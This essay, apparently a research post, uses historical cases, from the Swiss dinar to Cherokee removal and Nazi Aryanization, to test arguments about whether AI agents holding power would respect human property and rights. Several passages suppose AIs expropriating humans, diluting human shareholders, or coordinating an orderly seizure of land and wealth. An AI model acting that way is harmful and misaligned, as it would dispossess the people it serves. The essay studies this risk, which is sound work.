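One weakness of the comparison is that France controlled the Rhineland for 19 years but those three states for only three to six, which gave a new elite little time to form. Westphalia, on the other side of the Rhine, is a better comparison because it also went to Prussia. The French code had applied there only since 1810, and Prussia let it lapse while keeping it in the Rhineland. Edwards (2021), in *Can Institutional Transplants Work?*, adds that landlords in most of Prussia outside the Rhineland regained the power to judge civil disputes among their former serfs. Rhinelanders had relied on the code for longer, and their landlords had already lost much of their power by the sixteenth century, so fewer influential people wanted the old law back.

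Kopsidis and Bromley (2016) argue in *The French revolution and German industrialization* that even this contrast is overdrawn. In their account, Prussia never restored the old system of legal privilege in Westphalia, so economic life there went on much as it would have under the code. If so, much of the substance of the French rules survived even where the code was no longer in force.

Economists also disagree about whether the reforms made anyone richer. Acemoglu and Cantoni compared 19 German territories, using the share of people living in towns as a measure of prosperity. In their main estimate, 19 years of French rule was associated with an urban share about 12 percentage points higher by 1900. The estimate for that year is not statistically significant on its own, and they warn that the benefits are significant only in some versions of their analysis. Kopsidis and Bromley corrected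 31 of the 57 reform dates and found that the unoccupied territories had had the reforms for nearly as long as the occupied ones. They attribute the growth to coal. Edwards found no benefit from French rule after accounting for western Prussia's lead over the east before the French arrived.

The Rhinelanders' campaign makes sense whether or not the code raised the urban population by 1900. A merchant who held his warehouse under French law could lose it, or at least face years of argument about it, if the law changed.

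### English law without the king

The American colonists kept English common law after they rejected the king's authority in 1776. Judges had built up this law case by case, and it had governed land, debts and inheritance in the colonies. Virginia's revolutionary convention declared that year that the common law and general English statutes from before 1607 would stay in force until the legislature changed them. New York's constitution of 1777 kept the law as it had stood on 19 April 1775, the day the fighting began.

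The new American legislatures kept English common law by default, although nobody could have stopped them from starting afresh and many Americans resented everything English. The legislators were mostly landowners, merchants and lawyers. Their title deeds, the debts people owed them and their professional training depended on the common law, and a new code would have thrown these into doubt. Keeping the old law also saved them from having to agree on thousands of rules during a war. AI agents that wanted to replace human law would also have to decide what should happen to every existing deed and contract, although they might do this much faster.

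The legislators dropped the parts of English law that didn't suit them. New York excluded rules about allegiance to the king and rules that gave one church a privileged position. In 1776, Virginia abolished entail, which had prevented the heirs to some estates from selling them. In 1799, New Jersey forbade lawyers to cite English cases decided since independence. The general rule has nevertheless lasted for 250 years, and Virginia's statutes still provide that the common law of England applies except where the legislature has altered it.

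People could lose their rights even when the rules stayed the same. The American states that kept English property law also confiscated the estates of many colonists who had stayed loyal to the king.

### Property on the road to California

In the 1840s and 1850s, emigrants travelled overland to Oregon and California through country with no police or courts. A party short of oxen could have taken some from a weaker party without a sheriff coming after it. But *Law for the Elephant* (Reid, 1980) concludes that the emigrants took property rights very seriously and followed law hardly different from the law they had left behind.

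In *Knowing the Elephant*, Reid complains that legal historians had overlooked the hundreds of diaries, letters and memoirs that emigrants left. These show people using quite complicated ideas of ownership. According to Reid's *Tied to the Elephant*, most gold-seekers travelled in organised groups, such as joint-stock companies, in which each member owned a share, or messes, whose members were partners. When such a group broke up halfway, its members had to divide the wagons and animals they owned together. Emigrants also held their own trials, which Reid covers in *Prosecuting the Elephant* (1977).

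On the trail, both law itself and most of its particular rules survived without a state. Members of a company depended on one another for months, so they could punish a thief effectively. History Nebraska's *Crime Along the Overland Trail* describes a wagon train that expelled horse thieves, and suggests that shared hardship encouraged people to cooperate. Neither mutual dependence nor shared hardship explains why emigrants left the property of passing strangers alone. Reid attributes this mainly to the understanding of ownership they had brought from home, which is close to what Young means by an internalised norm.

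The evidence has limits. History Nebraska reports only a few documented thefts, but one emigrant complained of a band of white men who made a business of stealing horses and mules. Such thefts may be undercounted, because thieves had little reason to keep diaries. The journey also took only months, and the emigrants expected to live under courts again when it ended. They respected the property of people like themselves, but few of them paid for the grass their animals ate or the game they shot on land that belonged to Native Americans.

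The emigrants' law displaced an existing legal system in California, which had been part of Mexico until 1848 and took its property law from Spain. The gold rush soon made Americans a large majority, and in April 1850 the new state's legislature adopted the common law of England. It kept the Mexican rule that a married couple jointly own what either earns, and some people continued to apply other Mexican rules informally. In Louisiana, which the United States had bought from France in 1803, French-speaking landowners still had great influence in the legislature when it chose a legal system. They kept one based on French and Spanish law, and the state's private law still follows that tradition.

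Both places had lost the power that first imposed their law and had come under the same national government. Much of the difference came from the number of voting newcomers who were used to other rules. AI agents with votes could outnumber humans even faster, but they would be less likely to replace human law if it was also the law they had learned.

### Banknotes that nobody stood behind

Banknotes are a simple test of whether a rule needs an enforcer, because a note is worthless if nobody accepts it. Moneyness (2017), a blog on monetary economics, discusses two common explanations of why people accept banknotes. One is that governments force them to. The other is that notes that once had value keep it through custom, even after the institution behind them has gone.

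Events in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War tested these explanations. Kurdish parties ran the north of the country, beyond the reach of Saddam Hussein's government. Sanctions prevented Saddam from having banknotes printed abroad, so he had poor-quality ones printed at home. In May 1993, the central bank gave Iraqis three weeks to exchange the old 25-dinar notes. People in the north held about five sevenths of these notes and could not exchange them, so they kept using them. The notes became known as Swiss dinars because their printing plates came from Switzerland. King (2004) points out in *The Institutions of Monetary Policy*, a lecture he gave as governor of the Bank of England, that they circulated for ten years with no government, central bank or legal-tender law behind them.

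Swiss dinars held their value better than the official currency. Between the end of 1991 and 1995, the face value of Iraq's cash rose from 22 billion dinars to 584 billion, and prices rose by about 250 per cent a year. Nobody had issued Swiss dinars since 1989, so their number could only fall as notes wore out. A Swiss dinar started out equal to one of Saddam's dinars and was worth about 300 of them by the time his government fell in 2003.

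Scarcity explains why the Swiss dinar rose against a currency that Saddam was printing so freely, but not why it also rose against the US dollar. A dollar bought about 18 Swiss dinars in May 2002 but only 6 a year later, just after the invasion. King thinks it rose because people increasingly expected the north to stay out of Saddam's hands and a future Iraqi institution to honour the notes. The Swiss dinar rose with the price of a contract that paid out if Saddam lost power by the end of June 2003, and later fell when a similar contract on his capture became cheaper.

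Shopkeepers had accepted the notes for years when Saddam's fall seemed distant, because they expected other people to accept them too. This custom probably kept the notes in circulation, and the growing hope of redemption then raised their price from about 5.6 to 16.7 cents in a year. As a rough calculation, if people had ignored the notes' everyday use and valued them only for the chance that someone would one day redeem them for a fixed number of dollars, that chance must have tripled over the year, so it can't have been more than one in three in May 2002.

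The hope proved justified in July 2003, when the American-led occupation authority announced that it would replace both currencies with a new dinar, valuing each Swiss dinar at 150 of Saddam's. Anyone who had bought Swiss dinars at the peak lost about half of what they had paid in Saddam's currency. But the rate was generous given what the two currencies could buy. King reports estimates that an engineer's wages would have been equal in the two parts of Iraq at a rate of 128, the price of his suit at 133, and the price of his shoes at 100.

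The Kurdish authorities could have printed their own currency or adopted the dollar, but the two main Kurdish parties fought a civil war in the mid-1990s and would have had to agree on who controlled the printing press. A new currency might also have wiped out the savings of the people they governed. Because nobody could issue more of the old notes, those savings were safer than they would have been under many central banks. In this case, both the rule and the claims of the people who relied on it survived.

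### The shilling and its forgers

Somalia's state and central bank collapsed in 1991, yet people went on using Somali shillings. Luther and White, in *Positively Valued Fiat Money after the Sovereign Disappears*, point out that no government was accepting the notes for taxes or compelling creditors to take them. They argue that the shilling survived through inertia, because each trader remembered that everyone had taken shillings before and assumed they would continue to.

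Somali shillings, unlike Swiss dinars, were easy to copy. *A Case of Private Supply of Money in Stateless Somalia* (Mubarak, 2002) describes how rival factions brought in forged notes, which were needed because the old ones were wearing out, and how people came to accept them. More than 25 years after the state collapsed, a Financial Times report quoted in *Money without a Government* put the share of fakes at up to 98 per cent. By then, Somalia was planning to print official notes again with help from the International Monetary Fund.

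The value of a 1,000-shilling note fell from about 30 US cents in 1991 to 3 cents in 2008, when forging more stopped being profitable. If a note costs 3 cents to print and ship and buys 5 cents' worth of goods, a forger makes 2 cents on each one. Forgers will then bring in more notes until prices rise so much that a note buys only 3 cents' worth.

The shilling could have fallen much further. A 100,000-shilling note would have cost about as much to print as a 1,000-shilling one. If people had accepted it, forgers could have kept printing it until it too was worth only 3 cents, leaving 1,000 shillings worth 0.03 cents. But most Somalis refused denominations that had not existed before 1991. No official enforced this limit. It lasted in the same way as the habit of accepting shillings, because a trader who took an unfamiliar note risked being unable to pass it on.

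Forgers also gained from the convention and had every reason to preserve the currency, since their notes were worth printing only as long as people trusted shillings. But their printing took value from everyone who held shillings. By 2008, shillings saved since 1991 had lost nine tenths of their value in dollars, although people still accepted them.

Human owners could suffer a similar loss under AI management. Suppose humans hold all 100 shares in a company, and its AI managers issue 900 new ones to AI agents for almost nothing. The humans would still be registered as owners of 100 shares, but they would own only a tenth of the company. Company law often gives existing shareholders some protection against this, but that protection would also have to survive renegotiation, and the managers would have the most to gain from its repeal.

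### Trust along a vanished border

The Habsburg Empire, which ruled much of central and eastern Europe from Vienna, broke up in 1918. Its former border runs through several of today's countries, including Poland, Ukraine and Romania. Within each country, people on both sides have therefore had the same national laws and similar courts for about a century. Historians often describe the Habsburg administration as comparatively honest and well respected. In *The empire is dead, long live the empire!*, Becker, Boeckh and colleagues (2016) asked whether people on the former Habsburg side still trust officials more than people across the old border do.

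They compared survey answers from people living within a limited distance of the old border, on either side of it but in the same country. This removes differences between, say, Polish and Romanian courts. They also used a regression discontinuity design, which checks for a sudden change at a boundary. If trust only rises gradually from east to west, people a few miles apart should give similar answers. A jump at the old border is harder to explain by anything other than the border.

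People on the Habsburg side had more trust in the courts and police, and there was less corruption in both. Becker and colleagues repeated the analysis with imaginary borders some distance from the real one, to see whether any line would produce a similar result. They also tested whether the two sides had already differed before Habsburg rule, and whether people on the Habsburg side were more trusting of everyone. They believe all of these checks support a genuine effect of the empire.

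Morgan Kelly's *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019) shows that the results of many studies of how the distant past affects the present may be less certain than reported, because nearby places resemble each other for all sorts of reasons. Comparing people near a border reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The Habsburgs didn't draw their border at random, and it could coincide with an older difference that no surviving record measures.

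If the effect is real, people kept an expectation about how officials behave, rather than a particular law or a particular group's rights. The empire's laws are gone, and its German-speaking officials lost their positions. The expectation supports whatever law is in force, and it can sustain itself. Citizens who think a clerk is honest don't offer bribes, which gives the clerk less opportunity to become corrupt.

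New clerks can pick up a habit like this from older colleagues and from the public. Whether AI systems would do so is unclear. They could learn it from records of honest offices, but they might equally learn the practices of corrupt ones. If they replaced a whole office at once, no experienced colleagues would be left to correct them.

### Did the rules last because they suited the powerful?

In most of these cases, people who could change the rule, or influence those who could, benefited from keeping it.

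| Rule or habit | Who enforced it, and until when | Who could have changed it afterwards | How long it lasted | Who gained from keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French code in the Rhineland | France, until 1814 | The Prussian and other German governments | Until 1900 | Merchants and new landowners |
| Common law in the American states | Courts under the Crown, until 1776 | State legislatures | Still in force, much altered | Landowners, creditors and lawyers |
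| Property on the Overland Trail | Courts at home, until the emigrants left | Any strong enough group of emigrants | A journey of some months | Emigrants with animals and supplies to lose |
| Swiss dinars | Iraq's central bank, until 1993 | The Kurdish authorities | Until the exchange of 2003–04 | Anyone who held the notes |
| Somali shillings | Somalia's central bank, until 1991 | Traders, if enough acted together | More than 25 years | Traders and forgers |
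| Trust in courts and police | Habsburg officials, until 1918 | Later governments, and officials themselves | About 90 years | People who needed honest officials |

The American legislatures fit this explanation best. They kept the English rules that protected their deeds and debts and, in the same years, dropped the ones that served the king. The Rhineland fits less well, because the people who benefited most from the code were not the ones with the power to abolish it. Prussia had that power, but it gave way because it needed the taxes and loyalty of a rich province it had recently acquired. Humans under AI enforcers might hope for similar treatment, but only as long as the enforcers needed something from them.

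Self-interest explains much less about the Habsburg border. Policemen there could have made money by taking bribes, and none of the governments that followed the empire had any special reason to preserve its reputation. On the trail too, the strongest group could often have gained by taking what it wanted. These cases suggest that people can keep a habit for a time even when they would gain by breaking it. Nobody knows whether AI agents would have such habits or how long they would keep them.

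The explanation can also easily become true by definition. Almost every rule benefits somebody, so a historian who starts with a rule that survived can nearly always find a group that wanted it to survive. This objection applies less to the Rhineland, because the same code disappeared in neighbouring territories where a different group was in charge.

The six cases are also a biased sample, because people write books about currencies that outlived their central banks but rarely about those that became worthless within a week. A feature common among the survivors may be just as common among the failures. Suppose 100 rules lost their enforcers and 10 survived. If 8 of the 10 survivors had powerful beneficiaries, and so did 72 of the 90 rules that disappeared, the proportion would be 80 per cent in both groups and the support would have made no difference. Nobody has counted the failures in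 this way, so these cases show that rules can outlast their enforcers, but not how often they do.

The Confederate dollar did not outlast the government that issued it. The southern states that tried to leave the United States introduced it during the Civil War, and many of the notes promised payment after a peace treaty with the North. Southerners had used the notes for four years and had good reason to want them to keep their value. But the Confederacy had printed far too many, and its defeat in 1865 made them worthless. United States dollars were available as a replacement, and the victors did not want to honour the Confederate notes. In 1868, the Fourteenth Amendment prohibited the federal government and the states from paying any debt incurred in support of the rebellion.

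## Rights that lapsed once their protectors were gone

The Fourteenth Amendment made former slaves citizens and promised them the equal protection of the laws. In 1870 the Fifteenth Amendment prohibited states from denying anyone the vote because of race. Both have remained in the US Constitution, but by 1910 fewer than one in 200 black men in Louisiana could vote, because nobody with power there would uphold their right to. If AI agents enforced the law, humans would depend on them in the same way. The history of groups in this position is also a test of Assadi's argument that those who dispossess others have reason to fear being dispossessed next.

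### Black voters in Louisiana

Judge Wisdom reviewed nearly a century of this history in *United States v. State of Louisiana* (1963), when his court struck down one of the state's tests for voters. Federal troops had protected black voters after the Civil War, though not very well. The White League, an armed group that openly campaigned for white supremacy, fought the state government in the streets of New Orleans in 1874 and policed the election of 1876. President Rutherford Hayes withdrew the troops in April 1877.

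| Date | Black men registered | White men registered |
|---|---|---|
| 1867 | 84,527 | 45,189 |
| 1888 | 127,923 | 126,884 |
| January 1897 | 130,344 | 164,088 |
| January 1898 | 12,902 | 74,133 |
| March 1900 | 5,320 | 125,437 |

Black registration held up for about 20 years after the troops left. Louisiana's new constitution of 1879 banned racial qualifications for voting, and Wisdom suggests its drafters may have feared another federal intervention. White politicians also wanted black votes. In 1892 a dispute over the state lottery split both parties, and black votes were decisive in many parishes. But the registration figures exaggerate how freely black people could vote. *The Louisiana Story* describes riots and violence at the 1878 and 1884 elections, and black members of one parish's governing body who had to resign at gunpoint in 1879.

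Black voters could decide elections, which protected them as long as white factions competed for their support. But it also gave those factions a reason to agree to take away their vote. In 1896, some Republicans, Populists and sugar growers joined forces against the Democrats in a bitter election. Afterward, the Democratic governor asked for a convention to write a new constitution, and the convention's president said openly that its purpose was to stop black men from voting.

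Most of the collapse in black registration happened before the convention met in February 1898, according to the January figures in *The Louisiana Story*, although Wisdom attributes it to the new constitution. The legislature had passed a law in 1896 that made voters register again, and within a year black registration fell by 90 per cent and white registration by 55 per cent. The constitution then let many of the white men return to the rolls. It set literacy and property tests, but exempted any man who had been entitled to vote on or before 1 January 1867, along with his sons and grandsons. Black men in Louisiana had gained the legal right to vote later that year, so the clause could separate the two groups without mentioning race.

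Some white men still lost their votes. Wisdom puts the number at 20,000 to 30,000, and 64 Parishes' *Louisiana Constitution of 1898* reports that the restrictions affected poor white people who had joined the Populists. The constitution also introduced a poll tax, which Louisiana kept until 1934. But research by Luke Keele, William Cubbison and Ismail White, reported in Democracy Docket's *How Louisiana Disenfranchised Black Voters for Over a Century*, found that the state quickly adjusted rules that had accidentally excluded white voters. White men with little money or influence became less secure in their rights, while the men who had organised the exclusion were hardly affected.

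Other southern states did much the same. In Mississippi, fewer than 9,000 of 147,000 black people of voting age were registered after 1890, according to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media's *One Vote Less*. When the Supreme Court struck down Oklahoma's grandfather clause in 1915, Louisiana replaced its own with a test that required applicants to interpret a passage of the constitution to the registrar's satisfaction. Black people in Louisiana regained the vote on a large scale only after Congress passed the Voting Rights Act of 1965 and sent federal officials to register them. The share of black adults registered then rose from about a third to nearly 60 per cent in two years.

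### The Cherokees and the Supreme Court

In a 1791 treaty, the United States guaranteed the Cherokees all the land they had not already given up. Many Cherokees took up American farming methods, and in 1827 they adopted a written constitution modelled on the American one. Georgia responded by extending its own laws over the Cherokee territory it claimed. It imprisoned Samuel Worcester, a missionary, for living there without a state licence, and he appealed.

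In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia ignored the ruling, kept Worcester in prison until the following January, and held a lottery to distribute Cherokee land to its white citizens. President Andrew Jackson, who wanted the Cherokees to leave, did not try to stop the state. Too few people would carry out the Court's order, which is how courts lose authority in the model by Mailath and colleagues.

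In December 1835, a small group of Cherokees, acting without their government's authority, signed a treaty that exchanged the nation's remaining eastern land for $5 million and land in the West. The US Senate ratified it with one vote to spare. The guarantee of 1791 had lasted 47 years when the army began rounding up the Cherokees in 1838. About 16,000 people had to move to what is now Oklahoma, and a common estimate is that 4,000 died.

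Assadi argues that removing the tribes was a mistake even from a selfish point of view. Thomas Jefferson had wanted them to adopt modern farming, which needs less land, and then give up the land they no longer used. On AXRP, Assadi suggests the tribes might have needed only a tenth of their land. He thinks the policy was working with the Cherokees until Jackson abandoned it, out of racism and because the government couldn't keep settlers off their land. Tribes further west then had good reason not to trust American promises, which made later wars more costly.

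The link between removal and war is well supported in Florida, where many Seminoles refused to move and the resulting war lasted from 1835 to 1842. About 1,500 American soldiers died, and the usual estimates of the cost start at $30 million, about as much as the federal government's total spending in 1836. It is much harder to say how far Cherokee removal worsened the wars on the Great Plains decades later, because those wars also followed gold discoveries, railway building and broken treaties with the Plains tribes themselves.

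Assadi's contrast between Jefferson and Jackson is too sharp, though. In 1802, Jefferson's administration promised Georgia to buy out Indian land in the state as soon as it could do so peacefully and on reasonable terms. The next year, Jefferson wrote privately that he would be glad to see influential Indians run up debts at government trading posts, because they would then sell land to pay them. He also encouraged some Cherokees to move west. Jackson used much more force, but Jefferson had already committed the government to getting the land.

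Removal could also be costly for the country but profitable for its promoters. Claudio Saunt's *Unworthy Republic* (2020) describes how southern planters and northern investors profited from the land of the expelled tribes. Taxpayers throughout the country paid for the soldiers, so the people who gained bore little of the cost, as with the Portuguese Inquisition.

The Cherokees are a better example of Assadi's point than the Georgians who won land in the lottery, who had little reason to fear that somebody would do the same to them. In 1814, several hundred Cherokees fought alongside Jackson against a faction of the Creeks, another southern tribe, at the Battle of Horseshoe Bend. Jackson then made the Creeks give up more than 20 million acres, some of it belonging to Creeks who had fought on his side, and by 1838 the Cherokees had lost their own land too.

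### Two guarantees written into constitutions

When Britain left India in 1947, princes ruled more than 500 states covering about two fifths of the country. The British had annexed many such states before the rebellion of 1857, but largely stopped afterwards because loyal princes had proved useful. India's new government offered the rulers tax-free pensions, known as privy purses, in return for their states, and the constitution of 1950 guaranteed the payments. The Maharaja of Mysore received 2.6 million rupees a year, while some minor princes got only a few hundred.

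Once the princes had handed over their states, they had little left to bargain with. In September 1970 Indira Gandhi's government tried to abolish their pensions, but its constitutional amendment fell a fraction of a vote short of a two-thirds majority in the upper house. The president then withdrew official recognition from all the princes to make them ineligible. The Supreme Court overturned his order in December. Gandhi called an early election, won a large majority, and had the constitution amended to end the pensions in December 1971, almost 22 years after it came into force.

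By then the pensions cost about 48 million rupees a year, or roughly 0.01 per cent of national income. If the government had cared only about money, even a tiny risk of frightening other owners should have outweighed such a small saving. But the pensions were an unpopular privilege, and attacking them won votes. Similarly, owning only a small share of the world's wealth might not protect humans if AIs have a reason other than financial gain to take it.

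Other Indian property owners also became less secure, though probably not because the princes lost their pensions. The government had already nationalised 14 large banks in 1969. Another amendment in 1971 restricted the courts' power to decide whether owners had received enough compensation, and in 1978 property stopped being a fundamental right. The same political movement wanted all of these changes, so they might well have happened even if the princes had kept their pensions.

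Zimbabwe's white farmers had far more to offer than the princes. They produced much of the country's food and most of its tobacco, a leading export. The 1979 agreement that ended white rule required the new government to buy most of the farmland it wanted from willing sellers at market prices for ten years, and the government complied. When the guarantee expired in 1990, parliament made compulsory purchase easier, but the government took relatively few farms over the next decade. In 2000, about 4,500 commercial farmers, most of them white, still held more than a quarter of the country's land.

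In February 2000, voters in Zimbabwe rejected a draft constitution that would have let the government take farms without paying for the land. Within weeks, veterans of the independence war and other supporters of President Robert Mugabe began occupying farms, about ten years after the guarantee protecting the owners' land had expired. The Supreme Court ruled the occupations unlawful, but the police did little, and the chief justice left office early under pressure. A constitutional amendment in 2005 transferred the listed farms to the state and barred their owners from challenging this in court.

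Their exports didn't protect them because Mugabe faced a serious challenge in the June 2000 election, and tobacco earnings five years later would be of no use to him if he lost. A ruler in danger of losing power gives little weight to the future (he has a low discount factor), so he may destroy something he would otherwise have good reason to keep.

In Zimbabwe, the land seizures also made property less secure for those who had taken part. The new occupants got permission to use the land but didn't own it, and some politicians who fell out with the ruling party later lost farms it had given them. Many black farm workers, who had taken no part in the seizures, lost their jobs and homes. The economy shrank every year from 1999 to 2008. Economists disagree about how much of the decline to blame on the seizures, because the government was also printing money and fighting a war in Congo. Ian Scoones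 and colleagues found that many resettled farmers in Masvingo province were investing in their land and doing reasonably well.

### Taking from Jews while sparing other owners

Jews had been equal citizens throughout Germany since 1871. They used the same courts as other Germans, and many owned businesses. From 1933, boycotts and official pressure drove many to sell their firms to non-Jews, often for much less than they were worth, in what the Nazis called Aryanization. After the pogrom of November 1938, the government excluded Jews from nearly all business and imposed a special levy on their wealth. A collection of papers from the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum describes how special taxes, blocked bank accounts and confiscatory decrees took what they had left. Bajohr, in *The Beneficiaries of "Aryanization"*, ranks the transfer of Jewish assets under the Nazis among the largest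 transfers of property in modern times. The regime went on to murder most of the Jews who had not escaped.

Buchheim and Scherner (2006) argue in *The Role of Private Property in the Nazi Economy* that industrial firms kept a good deal of freedom, which suggests that expropriating one group does not necessarily make all property insecure. Despite rationing and licences, firms could still largely decide what to produce and where to invest. Even for war-related projects, the state usually offered them a choice of contracts instead of forcing them to take part, partly because it believed private owners would run their businesses more efficiently.

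In *Corporate Freedom of Action in Nazi Germany* (2009), Peter Hayes, a historian of German companies, accepts that the Nazi regime preferred inducements to force, but points out that it also coerced companies. It forced the sale of the aircraft maker Junkers in 1933, made firms finance a synthetic fuel company in 1934, and in effect confiscated iron ore fields from the steel industry in 1937. Hermann Göring overcame the steelmakers' resistance by threatening to prosecute them for economic sabotage. In October 1938, leading industrialists met to discuss his demand that they earn more from exports. According to the notes of the meeting, expropriation would be unavoidable if the state found their performance unsatisfactory.

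Hayes also describes firms that kept their property but lost much of their control over it. The tax on company profits rose from 20 per cent in 1935 to 55 per cent in 1942, and the state capped dividends. The chemical company Degussa wanted to build a new sodium plant in 1939, but an official refused it a permit and materials for three years. By then it was too late to finish the plant before the war ended.

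Hayes's evidence shows that industrialists had reason to fear the state, but not that they feared it because of what it was doing to Jews. The seizures he lists were meant to speed up rearmament and make Germany less dependent on imports, and the first of them came before most Jewish owners had lost their firms. A non-Jewish industrialist who cooperated could expect to keep his company. The case therefore supports Assadi's critics, who think a strong group can limit an expropriation to people with a clear identifying trait.

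Fear could even make people more willing to take part. Hayes reports that German banks financed Aryanization more eagerly in 1937 and 1938 partly because they worried that the state would set up its own company to do it. Such a company would strengthen the case for state ownership if it succeeded, and might ruin businesses that had often been the banks' customers if it failed.

Suppose a bank would earn 2 by financing these sales and lose 3 if a state company did so instead. If the sales will go ahead either way, taking part leaves the bank 5 better off. Refusing would protect neither Jewish owners nor the bank's own property. Assadi's argument depends on owners resisting the first expropriation for fear of being next, but these bankers took part in it.

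Assadi cites the pastor Martin Niemöller, who wrote the lines about failing to speak out when the Nazis came for others. Niemöller had supported Hitler and accepted discrimination against Jews until the regime's supporters tried to exclude Christians of Jewish descent from the clergy. The regime imprisoned him from 1937 to 1945. His experience shows that the boundary around a persecuted group can move, but it moved first to people close to it, such as Christians with Jewish grandparents and those who defended them. Most German property owners remained outside it.

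Many buyers of Jewish property eventually lost it. After 1945, the Western Allies introduced laws under which Jewish owners or their heirs could reclaim it, and in the Soviet zone the authorities expropriated large landowners and industrialists of all kinds. Foreign armies brought this about, not other Germans who had come to distrust the buyers and turned on them.

### Uganda after the expulsion

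In August 1972 the dictator Idi Amin announced that most of Uganda's Asians, estimated at between 50,000 and 80,000 people, had 90 days to leave. Most came from families who had moved there from British India, and they ran a large part of the country's trade and industry. Many had already lost Ugandan citizenship or had never obtained it. The government took over more than 5,000 of their businesses and farms and gave many of these to soldiers and supporters.

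Insecurity spread much faster than in Germany. That December, Amin began taking over British companies and tea estates. In 1975 he created a tribunal that could sentence traders to death for hoarding or overcharging. Armed soldiers could also take a shop from its new owner. After Amin's overthrow in 1979, a 1982 law allowed the expelled owners to reclaim their property, and many did so in the 1990s. Some people who had gained from the expulsion therefore lost those gains within about 20 years.

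The economic damage was severe. Sugar production, which Asian families had dominated, fell from about 150,000 tonnes in 1968 to under 3,000 in 1984. Shops sold their stock and couldn't replace it, and factories ran short of parts. The expulsion was not the only cause, since wars and Amin's other policies account for some of the decline.

The expulsion hurt Uganda in two ways. The country lost people who knew how to run its businesses, and the remaining owners became afraid to invest. AIs that expropriated humans who did no work would suffer only the second effect, because they would lose no useful skills. Nobody has managed to separate the two effects in Uganda.

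The German state also controlled its enforcers better than Uganda's did. German officials defined who counted as Jewish, registered Jews' assets and collected the proceeds, while Amin's soldiers often took things for themselves. An orderly government could more easily reassure everyone else that it would take from only one group. AIs that could verify one another's intentions might therefore carry out an expropriation more like Germany's than Uganda's.

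### Assadi's reading of conquest

Assadi argues that conquerors rarely took everything, in reply to writers on AI risk who cite technologically advanced societies that conquered others and took what they had. Aztec royalty became Spanish nobles, the city of Tlaxcala kept some of its land, and the rulers of Hyderabad kept theirs throughout British rule in India, until the new Indian state annexed Hyderabad in 1948. The Mongols considered turning northern China into pasture, but the adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded them to tax the Chinese instead.

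Historians would broadly accept these examples, with some corrections. Hernán Cortés did grant a town and its tribute to Moctezuma's daughter Isabel, but most people in central Mexico had to provide tribute or labour, and disease killed a large majority of them within a century. Hyderabad's ruler lost his state in 1948 but still received a pension. Assadi attributes the story about Yelü Chucai to *The Secret History of the Mongols*, but it comes from later accounts written to honour the adviser, which may give him too much credit.

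In these examples, the conquerors also left people with property because they could use those people. The Spanish needed local nobles to help them govern, the British needed allies, and Yelü Chucai argued that living farmers would pay taxes. Humans who did no work would not be useful to AIs in this way.

Conquerors often took more when they wanted land and had little use for the people living on it. Patrick Wolfe, a historian of Australia, made this distinction in *Settler Colonialism and the Elimination of the Native* (2006). Georgia's citizens, for example, wanted the Cherokees' fields and gold, and used other people to work them. AIs that wanted land and energy from people whose work they didn't need would be more like Georgia's settlers than the Mongols.

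Tasmania is the only case where Assadi thinks total expropriation was clearly rational for the conquerors. He gives two reasons why it was exceptional. The technological gap was enormous, because Tasmanians had been isolated for about 10,000 years and had lost many skills. They also shared no system of property with the British and had no authorities who could negotiate.

When British settlement of Tasmania began in 1803, several thousand Aboriginal people probably lived there. The worst fighting lasted from about 1824 to 1831 and killed more than 200 colonists and several hundred Aboriginal people. By 1835 nearly all the survivors were on Flinders Island, where most soon died. Aboriginal Tasmanians have many living descendants, particularly through women who lived with seal hunters on nearby islands. Assadi accepts that this population exists but describes the Tasmanians as basically extinct,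 a description many of the descendants reject.

The claim that negotiation was impossible is also doubtful. George Augustus Robinson, whom the colonial government employed to bring in the survivors, travelled among them for several years and persuaded many to leave by making promises. In 1846, eight of the people on Flinders Island petitioned Queen Victoria, saying they had given up their country under an agreement. In *Fate of a Free People* (1995), the historian Henry Reynolds relies heavily on this petition to argue that the survivors had negotiated an end to the war and that the government broke its side of the bargain.

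British officials regarded Aboriginal Tasmanians as subjects protected by the same law as settlers, but Aboriginal people had no means of using it. In about 1830, Governor George Arthur's government put up painted boards showing a settler hanged for killing an Aboriginal man, and an Aboriginal man hanged for killing a settler. Historians know of no settler whom the colony actually hanged for killing an Aboriginal man. Aboriginal people couldn't give evidence in court because they couldn't take a Christian oath.

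Assadi concludes that humans will be safer if AIs develop gradually inside human institutions than if a separate, powerful society of AIs suddenly confronts humanity. That seems right as a comparison with Tasmania, but sharing a legal system with stronger people did not protect German Jews or the Cherokees once officials stopped applying it to them. German Jews had shared a legal system with their neighbours for more than 60 years, and some were lawyers and judges. The Cherokees had won their case in the Supreme Court.

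Conquerors can also inflict a severe loss without taking everything. Assadi accepts on AXRP that Jefferson's plan was economically rational, although it might have left the tribes with a tenth of their land. He also says that if humans denied AIs all rights and eventually fought a war with them, humans might end up like the Cherokees, with less than they were supposed to get.

### From human groups to AIs

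| Group | How long the right lasted | How it ended | Did those who took part become less secure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters in Louisiana | About 20 years after the troops left | Registration laws and a new constitution | Poor white men did, in part |
| Cherokees | 47 years from the treaty of 1791 | State laws, a disputed treaty and the army | Settlers did not; the Cherokees had earlier helped defeat the Creeks |
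| Indian princes | Almost 22 years | Constitutional amendment | Other owners did, probably for separate reasons |
| White farmers in Zimbabwe | The 10 years guaranteed, then about 10 more | Occupations, then constitutional amendment | Yes |
| Jews in Germany | Unequal treatment began within months of the Nazis taking power | Forced sales, taxes and decrees | Mostly not, until defeat in the war |
| Asians in Uganda | 90 days from Amin's announcement | Expulsion and seizure | Yes |
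| Aboriginal Tasmanians | About 30 years from British settlement | War and removal | No |

When insecurity spread, it often first reached people in a similar position to the original victims. Louisiana's literacy and property tests excluded nearly all black voters and also some poor white men. The Cherokees, like the earlier victims, were a tribe with land that settlers wanted. This pattern fits Assadi's ladder argument for the AIs just above humans, but the most capable AIs would be more like Louisiana's leading Democrats.

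People in the middle often failed to see the danger or couldn't act on it. The Cherokees who fought at Horseshoe Bend presumably hoped that their service would protect them. AIs might be better at predicting such dangers, and they could read about these cases. But an AI that foresaw the danger would still need to believe that its refusal could stop the others, and the German bankers did not believe that theirs could.

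None of these cases tests Assadi's argument about obsolescence, in which AIs expect to end up in the same position as the humans they might rob, much as workers expect to become pensioners. White Georgians knew they would never become Cherokees, and no Indian member of parliament expected to become a prince.

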